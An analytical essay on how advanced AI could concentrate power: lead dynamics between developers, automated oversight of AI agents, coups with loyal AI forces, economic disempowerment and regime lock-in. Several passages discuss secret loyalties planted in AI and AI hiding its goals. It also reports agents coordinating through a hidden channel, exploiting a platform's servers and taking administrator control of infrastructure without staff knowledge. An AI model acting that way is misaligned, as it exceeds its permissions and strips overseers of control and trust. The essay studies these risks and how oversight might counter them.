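If capability grows at an ever-faster rate, a follower that stays four months behind the leader falls further behind in relative capability. If capability instead doubles every year, the leader is always about 26% ahead. But if capability grows as 1/(*T* − *t*), where *t* is the date and *T* is a date at which growth would become infinite, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is 1 + 4/(*T* − *t*), with time measured in months. The leader is 10% ahead forty months before *T*, twice as capable four months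 before, and five times as capable one month before. Real growth would have to slow down before *T*, and the follower could then catch up, unless the leader had already used its advantage to stop the follower. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions patents on an enormous scale and influence over regulation as ways to make a temporary lead permanent.

Davidson and colleagues cite Davidson's own estimate of a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone would produce as much progress as three years did at the pace of the early 2020s. A four-month lead would then be comparable to the gap between GPT-2, which struggled to write a coherent page, and ChatGPT.

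Edwards and Emberson reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were roughly four months behind the leading models. At the present pace of progress, a four-month lead would not give anyone the means to overpower a state, but it could matter a great deal if AI research began to accelerate itself.

There are signs of movement in that direction. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses an index to measure how much of its own AI research Claude carries out. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a general instruction under human supervision. It did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes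 that there is no standard method for such measurements, and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is itself a risk. The share of tasks that AI leads also does not measure the speed of progress, because the remaining tasks may be bottlenecks. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback loops from AI to better AI were not yet self-sustaining. This evidence suggests that the acceleration Davidson and colleagues describe has not begun, although one of its preconditions is developing quickly.

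A secret loyalty becomes easier to plant in an AI system as fewer people watch the research. Mint reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Automated monitors checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. A second automated system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reached a human. Machines therefore already do most of the monitoring, and how well it would guard against a dishonest executive depends on who controls the monitors. Anthropic published these figures voluntarily, and they give outsiders a rough idea of how much human oversight remains.

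The release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 tested part of the exclusive-access argument. Davidson and colleagues had predicted that developers would withhold advanced hacking capabilities from the public for safety reasons. OpenAI judged that Astra had crossed its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, a category for systems that can find and exploit previously unknown software flaws without human help (Clubic, *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Astra avec de nouveaux garde-fous contre les usages malveillants*). OpenAI had paused the model a month before its release for triggering safety protocols (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*). *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reported that a broad release would follow soon but that only a limited group of testers would be able to use the model's full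 power. According to Clubic, authorised professionals would get these capabilities next, through an extension of OpenAI's access programme, while paying subscribers would get a version with extra safeguards.

This is a mild form of exclusive access because the testers include people outside OpenAI, the company planned to give more people access, and other developers have strong models of their own. In November OpenAI launched a specialised version for security research, as Riley (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research in scope*. The restriction probably also made most people safer, because defenders could repair flaws before attackers had the same tools.

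The weak point is that a private company decided who could use a capability it considered critical, while the government had only an advisory role. Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra modelini duyurdu! Üst düzey güvenlik açıklarını buluyor* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that Astra went through a voluntary White House review and that officials asked for no changes to its safeguards. Insiders who can use such a model without its safeguards are also a greater concern in this threat model than the outside testers, and a staged release does not restrain them.

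The other assumptions remain further from reality. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (November 2025), a paper on American defence, found that AI did not yet appear to let small groups seriously threaten a nation's survival, and identified no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. That assessment predates Astra and may be out of date on hacking. But no army has handed its fighting over to machines, so the three routes that require widely deployed autonomous forces are not yet possible.

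### Will militaries be too cautious?

Davidson and colleagues accept that armies test their equipment thoroughly and that generals don't want to be overthrown by it, but they expect competition to weaken this caution. If a rival's weapons improve every few months, an army that spends years on testing will fall behind. Officers may also dismiss the risk of a coup as theoretical when the risk of losing a war seems immediate.

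Caution may also lead militaries to build AI forces that would carry out illegal orders. Today's military AI systems follow instructions, and their human operators are responsible for keeping within the law. A careful general would probably want to keep the systems obedient, because a weapon that can refuse orders is unpredictable in battle. But once there are no human operators, the same policy produces an army that never refuses an order. Reliability tests would not reveal the problem, because the robots would be working as intended.

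The objection is stronger against a company than against a head of state, because military security staff already look for hidden control by outsiders, whereas a president heads the chain of command they protect.

### Will rivals with comparable AI keep each other in check?

If the opposition, the courts and competing companies all have good AI, they can use it to uncover and resist a plot. This works well against a plotter who relies on exclusive access, and it is probably the best protection available while the leading models stay within a few months of each other.

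Giving everyone better AI helps much less against an openly loyal robot army. In the interview with Filan, Davidson explains that other people cannot install their own software on robots that the government owns. An opposition party can get excellent advice from its AI but has no legal authority to act on it. The government's advantage comes from holding office, so wider access to technology does not remove it.

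Rivalry between developers can still help if institutions use it. Davidson suggests that two companies could train their systems separately and check each other's for secret loyalties. An army could also let one company's AI control a robot and another company's AI switch the robot off, so that a plotter would have to compromise both AIs. This is an argument for having at least two suppliers and against merging all frontier development into a single national project, although Davidson thinks a very carefully designed project could be safer than the nearly unregulated companies of 2025.

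### Would a plotter dare to trust the AI?

Anyone who seizes power with AI has to rely on it completely. Filan argued to Davidson that a company that builds an AI with hidden goals has learned that AI can hide its goals, so it should wonder whether the AI is hiding some from the company too. He added that an executive who is 95% sure of the AI's loyalty still faces a 5% chance of handing it control of the world, and already has a comfortable life to lose.

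Davidson was not persuaded, because the company would have taught its AI to pass the tests that outsiders use, and the AI might still fail stricter internal tests it had never seen. A company about to sell the system to half the economy would also have accepted most of the risk already. He conceded to Filan that a plotter would want to get his AI into the armed forces before his competitors did, and that any doubts about its loyalty should slow him down.

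Misalignment protects the public from a coup only if the plotter knows about it. A leader who wrongly believed that his robots were loyal could still carry out a successful coup and then lose power to them.

Events in 2026 have given potential plotters more reason to worry that an AI system would not obey them. Clubic reports that in July, agents based on an earlier OpenAI model exploited a flaw in the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and coordinated through a hidden channel without any human telling them to. OpenAI noticed a week later. Cumhuriyet reports a separate disclosure that an experimental version of Astra had taken administrator control of part of OpenAI's own infrastructure without the staff's knowledge. OpenAI suspended part of Astra's training for two weeks to add controls, but it began releasing the model about a week after the second disclosure. If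 developers accept that much uncertainty for commercial reasons, someone who badly wants power may accept it too.

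## Economic theory: how automation could produce an oligarchy without a coup

An oligarchy could also form without anyone planning it. Companies would replace workers because machines are cheaper, governments would tax whoever has the money, and eventually most people would have little that the powerful need. Carvalho regards this as an unlikely worst case. If it does happen, he expects it to result from short-sighted adaptation rather than design.

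### From wages to political leverage

The labour share is the part of a country's income that people receive for their work:

labour share = (average pay × number of workers) / total income

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers, and the rest goes to the owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and software. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) puts the American labour share at around 60% for over a century. Carvalho cites research that puts it at its lowest level since the Great Depression, so a decline caused by AI might be hard to distinguish from one that had already begun.

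Suppose workers receive 60 of an economy's total income of 100, and AI then takes over much of the work. Total income rises to 150 while wages fall to 45, so the labour share drops to 30% and the owners' income rises from 40 to 105. The labour share would also be 30% if total income had risen to 300 and wages to 90. Workers would then be richer than before but would direct a smaller part of the economy, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. They also describe a worse case, absolute disempowerment, in which AI-run businesses bid up the price of land and energy until people cannot afford necessities.

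Rising wages would not show that workers were safe. Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model in which wages grow early in automation, then collapse before machines can do everything.

Suppose the government in the example taxes wages at 30% and capital income at 20%. Before automation, it collects 18 from workers and 8 from owners. After automation, with wages at 45, it collects 13.5 from workers and 21 from owners. Total revenue rises, but the share that comes from workers falls from 69% to 39%.

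Carvalho fears that the government would become poorer. Income tax receipts would fall just as unemployed people needed support, and companies can report their profits in tax havens. If the owners in the example avoided half their tax, total revenue would be 24, less than the original 26. The government would have to make a deal with the AI companies, which would gain a say in what it pays for. Carvalho also imagines a rich family that converts its car factory to make robots, which grow its food and clean its house. The family no longer sells cars or pays wages, so the government has no transactions to tax.

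The last step in the argument links tax to political power. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they relied on their citizens for taxes, labour and military service. Carvalho adds that nineteenth- and twentieth-century European elites shared wealth and power partly to prevent riots and strikes, which would have stopped production. Workers cannot stop production by striking if machines do the work.

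### Who ends up in charge

Carvalho describes three "amplifiers" that could turn automation into oligarchy. The first is economic concentration. Governments that want growth and fear foreign rivals exempt AI companies from ordinary rules, help finance them and protect their secrets. The companies use these advantages to buy energy suppliers, chipmakers and other businesses. Once a customer has dismissed its staff and rebuilt its operations around a company's AI, the AI company can also raise its price and take most of the customer's profit.

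The second amplifier is the end of mutual dependence between classes. Even a brutal feudal lord needed peasants to grow his food and a steward to run his estate. An elite with capable robots would need neither, and Carvalho thinks such an elite would have no material reason to support public schools, health care or a basic income.

His third amplifier is a collapse in human skill. Google DeepMind's AlphaCode performed at the level of the median entrant in programming competitions, and its successor beat 85% of entrants. A teenager who reads about these results may decide not to learn programming. If enough teenagers do so, the program will outperform a larger share of the next generation without having improved, and employers will have more reason to use it.

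In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare a country whose income comes from AI to a rentier state, which gets most of its income from a resource such as oil rather than from taxing its people. A government that relies on taxes has a reason to build schools and roads, because it gains when its citizens become more productive, but one that relies on oil gains much less from doing so. The intelligence curse is the same loss of incentive in a country that relies on AI.

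*The Intelligence Curse* suggests watching where governments get their money. It reports that corporate taxes supplied an average of 11.5% of state revenue in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, in 2022. Oil supplied about 30% of Norway's state revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If rich countries came to rely on AI companies as Norway and Saudi Arabia rely on oil, that would be a sign that the curse had begun. Drago and Laine expect it to be worse than the oil version, because oil runs out and oil states still need people to staff their armies and ministries.

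Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to run them. A company that lets AI make its investment decisions may beat one that waits for human approval, and a government that automates its administration may gain on its rivals. Each decision makes sense for whoever makes it, but together they could leave even the owners of AI companies with only formal authority over systems that work too fast for them to direct. Kulveit and colleagues consider this outcome a catastrophe, but it would not be an oligarchy, because no small group of people would be in control.

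This disagreement affects which remedies might help. Carvalho's first amplifier would weaken if AI became cheap enough for anyone to build and run. He took that possibility more seriously after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong, inexpensive model in January 2025. His other two amplifiers, and the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, could continue even if AI were cheap and widely owned.

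All three accounts depend on AI eventually doing nearly everything that people now do for pay. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled with a fifth of paid work beyond machines, the people who did that work could still strike, and governments would still have a reason to train them.

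### Could one country outgrow the rest?

The same process could concentrate power between countries. Suppose a country produces 26% of world output, close to the American share, and automation allows it to grow by 30% a year while everyone else grows by 3%. After *t* years, the ratio of its output to the rest of the world's is

(0.26 / 0.74) × (1.30 / 1.03)^*t*

The country produces half of world output after about 4.5 years and 99% after about 24 years. No other country becomes poorer in this example. Other countries' output doubles over the 24 years, but this country's grows more than 500-fold.

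The gap between the two growth rates is an assumption. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explains how such a gap could arise. If a country can turn its output into more AI systems and robots, which then produce more output, its growth becomes faster than exponential, and an early lead widens as it could between AI developers. In Forethought's model, the growth rate is proportional to output, so an economy three times the size of another has three times the growth rate. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

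Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. The model treats each country as self-contained, but countries that trade freely with one another grow more like a single large economy. If the United States had 25% of world output and the other countries formed a bloc with 75%, the bloc would grow faster. In this model, a country needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else combined. A head start in AI might raise a country's share that high. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought estimates that a comparable rise would give the United States about 70%.

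However, no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and a country that stopped trading would have to reinvent them. If breaking off trade cut the leader's output by two-thirds and left everyone else's unchanged, the leader in the numerical example would be set back by a little under five years. A government that wanted dominance might accept the delay, or threaten to break off trade to get better terms.

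Forethought finds the spread of technology the hardest objection to answer. Followers can copy what the leader had to invent, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. If copying let the rest of the world grow by 15% a year instead of 3%, the leader would need about 8.5 years to reach half of world output and 46 years to reach 99%. If everyone else matched the leader's growth rate after ten years, the leader's share would stop at 78%.

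Copying also happens through ordinary business. American AI systems would be most useful alongside factories and workers, most of which are in other countries. An American company might advise a German manufacturer on how to build robots in Germany with machines the manufacturer already owns. If several AI companies competed for the contract, the manufacturer might keep most of the profit. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid many sales that would make the United States richer. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that leaks would become much rarer once AI systems did the research, since no human employee would know the secrets. That may be true of research, but a customer could still learn how a robot works by taking it apart.

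Physical limits would slow a 500-fold expansion. The leader would need enormous amounts of energy and raw materials, and other countries could catch up once it ran out of technological improvements to make. Forethought replies that a country with 90% of world output could make a temporary lead permanent by using it to claim most of the solar system's resources, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth.

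Other countries would also have years to react as they watched a rival's economy double in under three years, then double again. They could impose an embargo, sabotage data centres or threaten war. Forethought deliberately leaves military intervention out of its analysis, which may be its most important omission. Even a country with 99% of world output would not automatically control the rest. North Korea produces a tiny fraction of world output, yet its nuclear weapons make other states careful.

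A leading country would not be an oligarchy if its own citizens still governed it. But oligarchy could help a country keep its lead. Forethought observes that a leader could block the spread of technology only with a large, well-coordinated effort. A small group that had already seized power at home could organise this more easily than a democracy whose companies want to export.

A single company would find this harder. Forethought estimates the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. A company that had a monopoly on the best AI, owned $1 trillion of factories and robots, and expected to lose its monopoly in nine months would have to double its capital every month to overtake everyone else. Forethought originally estimated that capital would double about once a year after AI reached human level, so overtaking everyone else would take almost nine years. According to a later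 note on the same page, the faster pace is more plausible if much better software comes first. Even then, the government would have to let the company build an industrial base larger than the country's own.

### What the labour market showed by mid-2026

If AI is starting to take over paid work, employment figures should show it early. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked employment at a fixed set of American firms that use the payroll company ADP, with 3.5 to 5 million workers in the sample each month. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do and compared workers of different ages.

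The study found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. Employment rose by about 4% even in the 20% of occupations most exposed to AI.

Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations more exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones, compared with a gap of 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them.

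The summary of *The Intelligence Curse* on the Effective Altruism Forum predicts "pyramid replacement", in which companies first stop hiring junior staff and then lay off more senior staff. The payroll data resemble the first stage and show no sign of the second. They also fit explanations other than AI. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT appeared, and he suspects remote work. OPB also reports a Federal Reserve Bank of New York analysis that linked unemployment among young graduates to remote work and found that AI did not explain it. Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists blamed interest rates.

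Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked several of these alternatives. The gap remained when they allowed for remote work and interest rates, and when they left out technology firms and computer occupations. It also kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. But they acknowledge that some of the gap began before ChatGPT, that it shrinks when they control for education, and that national surveys show a weaker pattern. They present their findings as descriptive, not as proof that AI caused the gap.

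Broader figures are less alarming. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over three years for young people with and without degrees, although graduates are much more likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. This is good evidence that AI is not the main reason for the weak job market, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect in particular occupations. Conversable Economist's *The Job Market for Recent College Graduates* (2026) puts unemployment among recent graduates at just over 5%, though the gap between them and all graduates seems to be widening. In a brief for SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, Mahoney, McEntarfer and Wahal (2026) note that other researchers have found similar declines in the hiring of young workers in exposed occupations in the United States and Britain.

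Even if AI caused the whole gap, a shortfall among workers in their early twenties is far from a collapse in the labour share. The finding is more relevant to Carvalho's third amplifier. Junior jobs give people the experience that still protects their older colleagues, so firms that stop hiring beginners may have fewer experts to hire later.

### New work and cheaper goods

Earlier automation created new tasks for people, and many economists expect AI to do the same. Even if AI were better than people at everything, employers would have a reason to hire people for the work where AI's advantage was smallest, as long as AI capacity was scarce. Carvalho replies that when industrial machines took over manual work, people moved to mental work, but if AI displaces them from mental work, they may have no other kind of work to move to.

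Comparative advantage guarantees that people can find something useful to do, but that work may pay poorly. If an AI system can do a job for a dollar an hour, an employer has little reason to pay a person more than that to do it. Jobs in which customers insist on a human are an exception. Drago and Laine respond that parents may well want human teachers, but somebody has to fund the schools. Their response is weaker for a country whose voters can still make the government fund them.

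Competition could also spread the gains. If many companies sell similar AI, prices fall and customers get most of the benefit. Models that anyone can download are about four months behind the leading ones, which suggests that no developer could charge monopoly prices for long. Carvalho accepts this possibility but warns that the profits may move elsewhere. In the 1990s investors expected the companies that built the internet's equipment to make fortunes, but Google, Facebook and Amazon later earned far more by running platforms on top of it. Low prices also don't help people with no income, and the owners of land and power stations can still charge for things that AI doesn't make plentiful.

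Somebody has to buy what the machines produce, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy. Companies therefore share an interest in having customers who can pay, but each one gains by cutting its own wage bill whatever the others do. Drago and Laine think the economy could eventually do without ordinary consumers, because companies and states would trade energy, computing power and robots with one another, and rich people would commission projects. They show that such an economy is conceivable, but they don't show that it would develop while most people could still vote for a share of the income.

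### Voters who no longer earn wages

A majority with no wages would have a strong reason to vote for taxes on capital. Retired people already receive large incomes from the state without working, and governments that cut their pensions lose votes. Carvalho himself cites Social Security, the American public pension, as a programme that would be politically impossible for any government to end.

He doubts that taxing the rich would be as easy. France raised its top income tax rates steeply in 2013, but many high earners left, the tax brought in little, and the government dropped it the next year. AI companies would also have more money for lobbying and persuasion than any industry before them. Drago and Laine add that a country that taxed AI to pay for a basic income might fall behind one that didn't.

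Kulveit and colleagues raise a subtler problem that remains even if redistribution succeeds. If the state pays most people's living costs, it can pressure them by reducing or withholding the payments, and they no longer have economic leverage to resist. Redistribution would relieve poverty, but people would depend on the state continuing to behave well.

In a healthy democracy, automation alone probably would not produce an oligarchy. But it would weaken the constraints that leaders now face from strikes and from the government's need for willing employees and taxes from workers. The country would then depend more on elections to constrain its leaders, and an elected leader who wanted to dismantle the other checks on his power would meet less resistance.

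### The record of oil states

The analogy with oil depends on evidence that oil harms politics, and that evidence is mixed. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had slightly more than $8,000 a year per person in resource income between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by a single autocrat since the 1970s. According to figures that *The Intelligence Curse* takes from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea it fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's small circle kept the oil money.

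Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by the threat of revolt. Rulers who feared their people built welfare states, as most of the Gulf monarchies did. Drago and Laine are not much reassured by this, since a government with AI surveillance and armed drones would have less to fear. A ruler who depended on AI would therefore have less incentive to provide welfare than the Sultan of Oman had.

Drago and Laine also cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti (2019), which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not. Norway is the best-known success. Its sovereign wealth fund holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each inhabitant. The Democratic Republic of Congo has vast mineral deposits but is among the five poorest countries in the world. One reader of the LessWrong edition of *The Intelligence Curse* objects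 that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove that institutions made the difference. The objection is fair, and Masi and Ricciuti's study of many countries is better evidence.

The mixed record counts against any claim that income without workers must lead to oligarchy, though it is more encouraging for established democracies than for autocracies. Norway had been a stable democracy with honest officials for decades when it found oil. If AI revenue works the same way, institutions would need to be strong before the money arrives.

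## Theory of lock-in: whether such a regime could last

A dictatorship or oligarchy that AI helped to create would still face the dangers that ended earlier ones, including quarrels among the rulers, the death of a leader and rivals abroad. Researchers who study lock-in ask whether AI could also remove those dangers.

### Why totalitarian regimes softened or fell

In "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived because of something inherent in the system or by lucky accident. He thought they could have lasted much longer. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and only defeat in war removed the Nazis. Hitler had no serious opponents at home, and his generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy, so nothing in the system forced him into the war that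 destroyed his regime.

Totalitarian rule weakened under Stalin's and Mao's successors. Nikita Khrushchev kept the structure of Stalin's state but killed far fewer people, released most of the slave labourers and admitted that Stalin had been a tyrant, which demoralised the party. As Stalin's generation aged, reliable veterans to lead the party became harder to find. In 1985 the party chose Mikhail Gorbachev, whose moderate reforms soon went further than the system could survive. Deng Xiaoping turned China from a totalitarian country into an authoritarian one within a few years of Mao's death. Caplan denies that economic failure explains these changes, because communist rule was most secure while millions were starving. In his view, totalitarianism ended when new leaders no longer wanted to sacrifice the lives and wealth it required.

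He thinks they lost faith largely because freer countries were visibly richer and happier, and senior officials were the most likely to see those countries for themselves. A regime can cut itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but then it cannot borrow foreign ideas and may fall so far behind that its neighbours can remove it at little risk. A totalitarian regime therefore needs contact with the outside world to keep up with other countries, but it also needs isolation to keep its future leaders loyal. A world dictatorship would escape this dilemma, since it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Ordinary authoritarian regimes hardly face it, because many offer their citizens a tolerable life. The prosperous oligarchy that Hadshar imagines would have even less to fear from comparison with other countries.

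Caplan expected better surveillance to add little to a totalitarian regime's lifespan, because the threat came from secret sceptics inside the party rather than from the public. He worried more about brain scans that could expose these sceptics, genetic selection that could prevent their birth, and medicine that could keep a dictator alive. He did not list AI officials, but they would also protect a regime from this threat if they could not become sceptics.

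Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand more, though he admitted that this involves guesswork. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. These numbers imply that he gave a single world government at most about a one-in-five chance, since 20% of 25% is already 5%. Nearly all the risk he saw came from countries merging, which he expected to happen gradually and by consent, as in the European Union. Nick Bostrom had suggested that a country might instead use a breakthrough in AI to subdue the rest. Caplan replied that no country could keep such a breakthrough to itself for long enough. If he was wrong about that, there is reason to expect the danger sooner.

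### How low the risk of collapse would have to be

If a regime has the same probability *h* of collapsing each year, its chance of surviving *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*.

| Risk of collapse each year | Time until half of such regimes have fallen | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5 years | 0.6% | practically zero |
| 1% | 69 years | 37% | 0.004% |
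| 0.1% | 693 years | 90% | 37% |
| 0.07% | 990 years | 93% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 6,900 years | 99% | 90% |

An annual collapse risk of 5% is close to the historical record, in which the median autocratic regime lasted 14 years. Even if AI removed most causes of collapse, such a regime would probably not last a thousand years. In Svolik's data, foreign intervention removed about 5% of the leaders who lost office unconstitutionally. If the same share applied to regimes and AI eliminated every other cause, the annual risk would fall from 5% to about 0.26%. Half of such regimes would then fall within about 260 years, and about 7% would last a thousand.

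The historical average can also understate the chance of permanence, because regimes differ in durability. Suppose that nine out of ten future dictatorships have a 5% annual risk of ending and the tenth has a risk of 0.01%. About 9% of them will last a thousand years, all from the durable minority, even though the average initial risk of about 4.5% would imply that none will. Evidence from past regimes cannot settle whether AI could create a durable kind that has never existed.

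### What AI would have to do

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that such a regime could last. Their argument assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that an institution with AGI could preserve its goals without loss, carry them out faithfully and stop anyone from disrupting it. They claim only that this is feasible and say little about how likely anyone is to attempt it.

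Human institutions have difficulty preserving goals because written instructions can't cover every new situation. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology. A regime with AGI could store an AI system that had spent a long time learning what the founders wanted, and consult it whenever a new case arose. Storing several copies would protect the system from decay. If each of three copies has an independent 1% chance of an error in a particular digit, the chance that most copies are wrong is about 0.03%. With five copies it is about 0.001%. Keeping the copies in many places would protect them against anything short of a worldwide disaster or deliberate destruction.

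This step assumes that errors occur independently in each copy, and that an artificial mind can capture complicated human wishes. If both assumptions hold, the regime no longer has a succession problem, because the authority it consults does not age or die.

Finnveden and colleagues report conflicting evidence on how much succession matters. They cite a then-unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. That fits the record of coups, which remove many dictators long before old age would. But for rulers like Stalin and Mao, who had made themselves safe from their colleagues, death is a much larger share of the remaining threat to their rule.

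Faithful execution requires solving the alignment problem, though an easier version than the one AI developers face. Roughly human-level systems would be enough, and because a dominant regime could ban competing AI, its own systems could be slow and expensive. It could test them in simulated crises and reset them often to a state it had already checked. Fresh copies could supervise long-running copies that might have changed. A regime that managed all this would not depend on soldiers and officials who might switch sides, and so would remove the cause of most past coups.

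If the institution already had uncontested military and economic dominance, it could prevent disruption by watching everyone else closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power, or founding a colony beyond its reach. This would remove the danger of foreign invasion and popular revolt.

In 2022, renting hardware roughly as powerful as a human brain cost about $10 an hour, according to Finnveden and colleagues. At that price, one artificial watcher for each of eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times world output. Computing prices have fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. If they kept falling at even the slowest of these rates, the annual cost would drop to about $3 trillion in thirty years. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution could manage with much less surveillance. Natural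 catastrophes are a comparatively small threat. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate of a 1 in 10,000 chance per century that one would end or permanently cripple civilisation, which is about one in a million per year.

They consider the arguments about preserving goals and preventing disruption solid, but are less certain of the argument about faithful execution. They are especially confident that a civilisation on Earth could remain stable for millions of years, because it could give up growth and new technology to do so. They think it more likely than not that stability for even a trillion years is possible, unless aliens intervene.

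Finnveden and colleagues' argument proves less about dictators because it assumes an institution that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set up and arm. A small group that had seized one country would first have to win that position. It would also have to survive the upheavals of a period in which AGI could greatly speed up technological and political change. If upheavals came ten times as often, a 5% annual risk of losing power would become about 40%. Finnveden and colleagues draw a different lesson from the same speed. They argue that rulers would have to devote substantial resources to stability just to stay in power for their own lifetimes, and might then need few more to stay for an extra few centuries.

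### How short rule could become permanent

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill adds several ways a ruler's values could last. Medicine might stop ageing, or a ruler might copy his mind. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s training an AI to imitate him closely, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Rulers could also design the next generation. Most new minds would probably be AI systems whose preferences their makers could choose, and the same might eventually be true of human children. Citizens designed to be loyal would support the regime sincerely, so it would need neither terror nor surveillance and would be locked in without being totalitarian.

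People might even alter their own minds so that no evidence could shake their religion or their loyalty to a party. Eventually there might be no important inventions left to upset the existing order.

MacAskill also describes how lock-in could happen without a world ruler. If defence became far easier than attack, several powers could hold their territory indefinitely. He thinks this could happen in space, where whoever first claimed a star system might keep it for good.

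Much of this requires technology well beyond AGI, but MacAskill argues that a ruler does not need it all at once. A government that is secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next twenty, then use those twenty to secure forty more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

A government with a constant 10% risk of losing power in each decade has about a 0.003% chance of lasting a thousand years. If the 10% risk instead applied to periods that doubled in length, starting with a decade, the government would have about a 48% chance of surviving the first seven periods, which total 1,270 years. It would still fall eventually, because each new period would carry the same risk. If the risk also halved with each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the chance that the government would never fall would be about 81%. The constant yearly risk in the table is therefore a poor model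 of a regime that keeps getting better at protecting itself. But nobody knows whether the risk would keep shrinking, and it would stop shrinking if there were one important danger the regime could not remove.

In a summary of his paper, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill says he is "not very confident" that such events will occur within our lifetimes. He puts the chance that an intelligence explosion begins within ten years at over one in three. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) think that lock-in this century is at least as likely as human extinction, and that the most plausible mechanisms are AGI-enforced institutions and the division of space. They give no number, and they count much more than dictatorship as lock-in, including a liberal constitution that AI systems upheld for ever. Their judgement is therefore weak evidence about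 the probability of a permanent dictatorship, which must be lower than the probability of lock-in of any kind.

### Rivals who survive

In *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, Karnofsky treats lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case that this may be the most important century in history. He thinks technology could largely remove ageing, generational turnover, natural disasters and governments' inability to see what their subjects are doing. Competition between societies looks harder to remove, because other societies can still attack a government that has complete control at home.

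Karnofsky takes this objection from the blog of the economist Robin Hanson. As Karnofsky describes it, Hanson thinks competition would produce a population so large that its members had to work almost all the time to survive. The most productive and aggressive beings would spread, regardless of what any founder had wanted. That future could be grim, but no small group would control it. In his 2022 review *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson agreed with most of an earlier book by MacAskill but disagreed about lock-in.

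Competition might end in several ways, though Karnofsky does not claim to know whether any will happen. A developer that reached advanced AI a few months early might gain the equivalent of centuries of progress and defeat everyone else. The great powers might agree to divide the galaxy between them, or space settlements might prove too hard to attack.

An outright victory would require rivals to stay behind for long enough, which Caplan thought implausible. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes one possible outcome of AGI in which "competitors soon catch up" and little changes. Treaties and strong defences would instead let several regimes last side by side. Some might be free, and their example could again weaken a dictatorship's confidence. If AI systems did the work of party officials, that example would have less effect than it had on the Soviet Union, because the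 regime would need few people who believed in it, though the ruler and his heirs could still lose faith.

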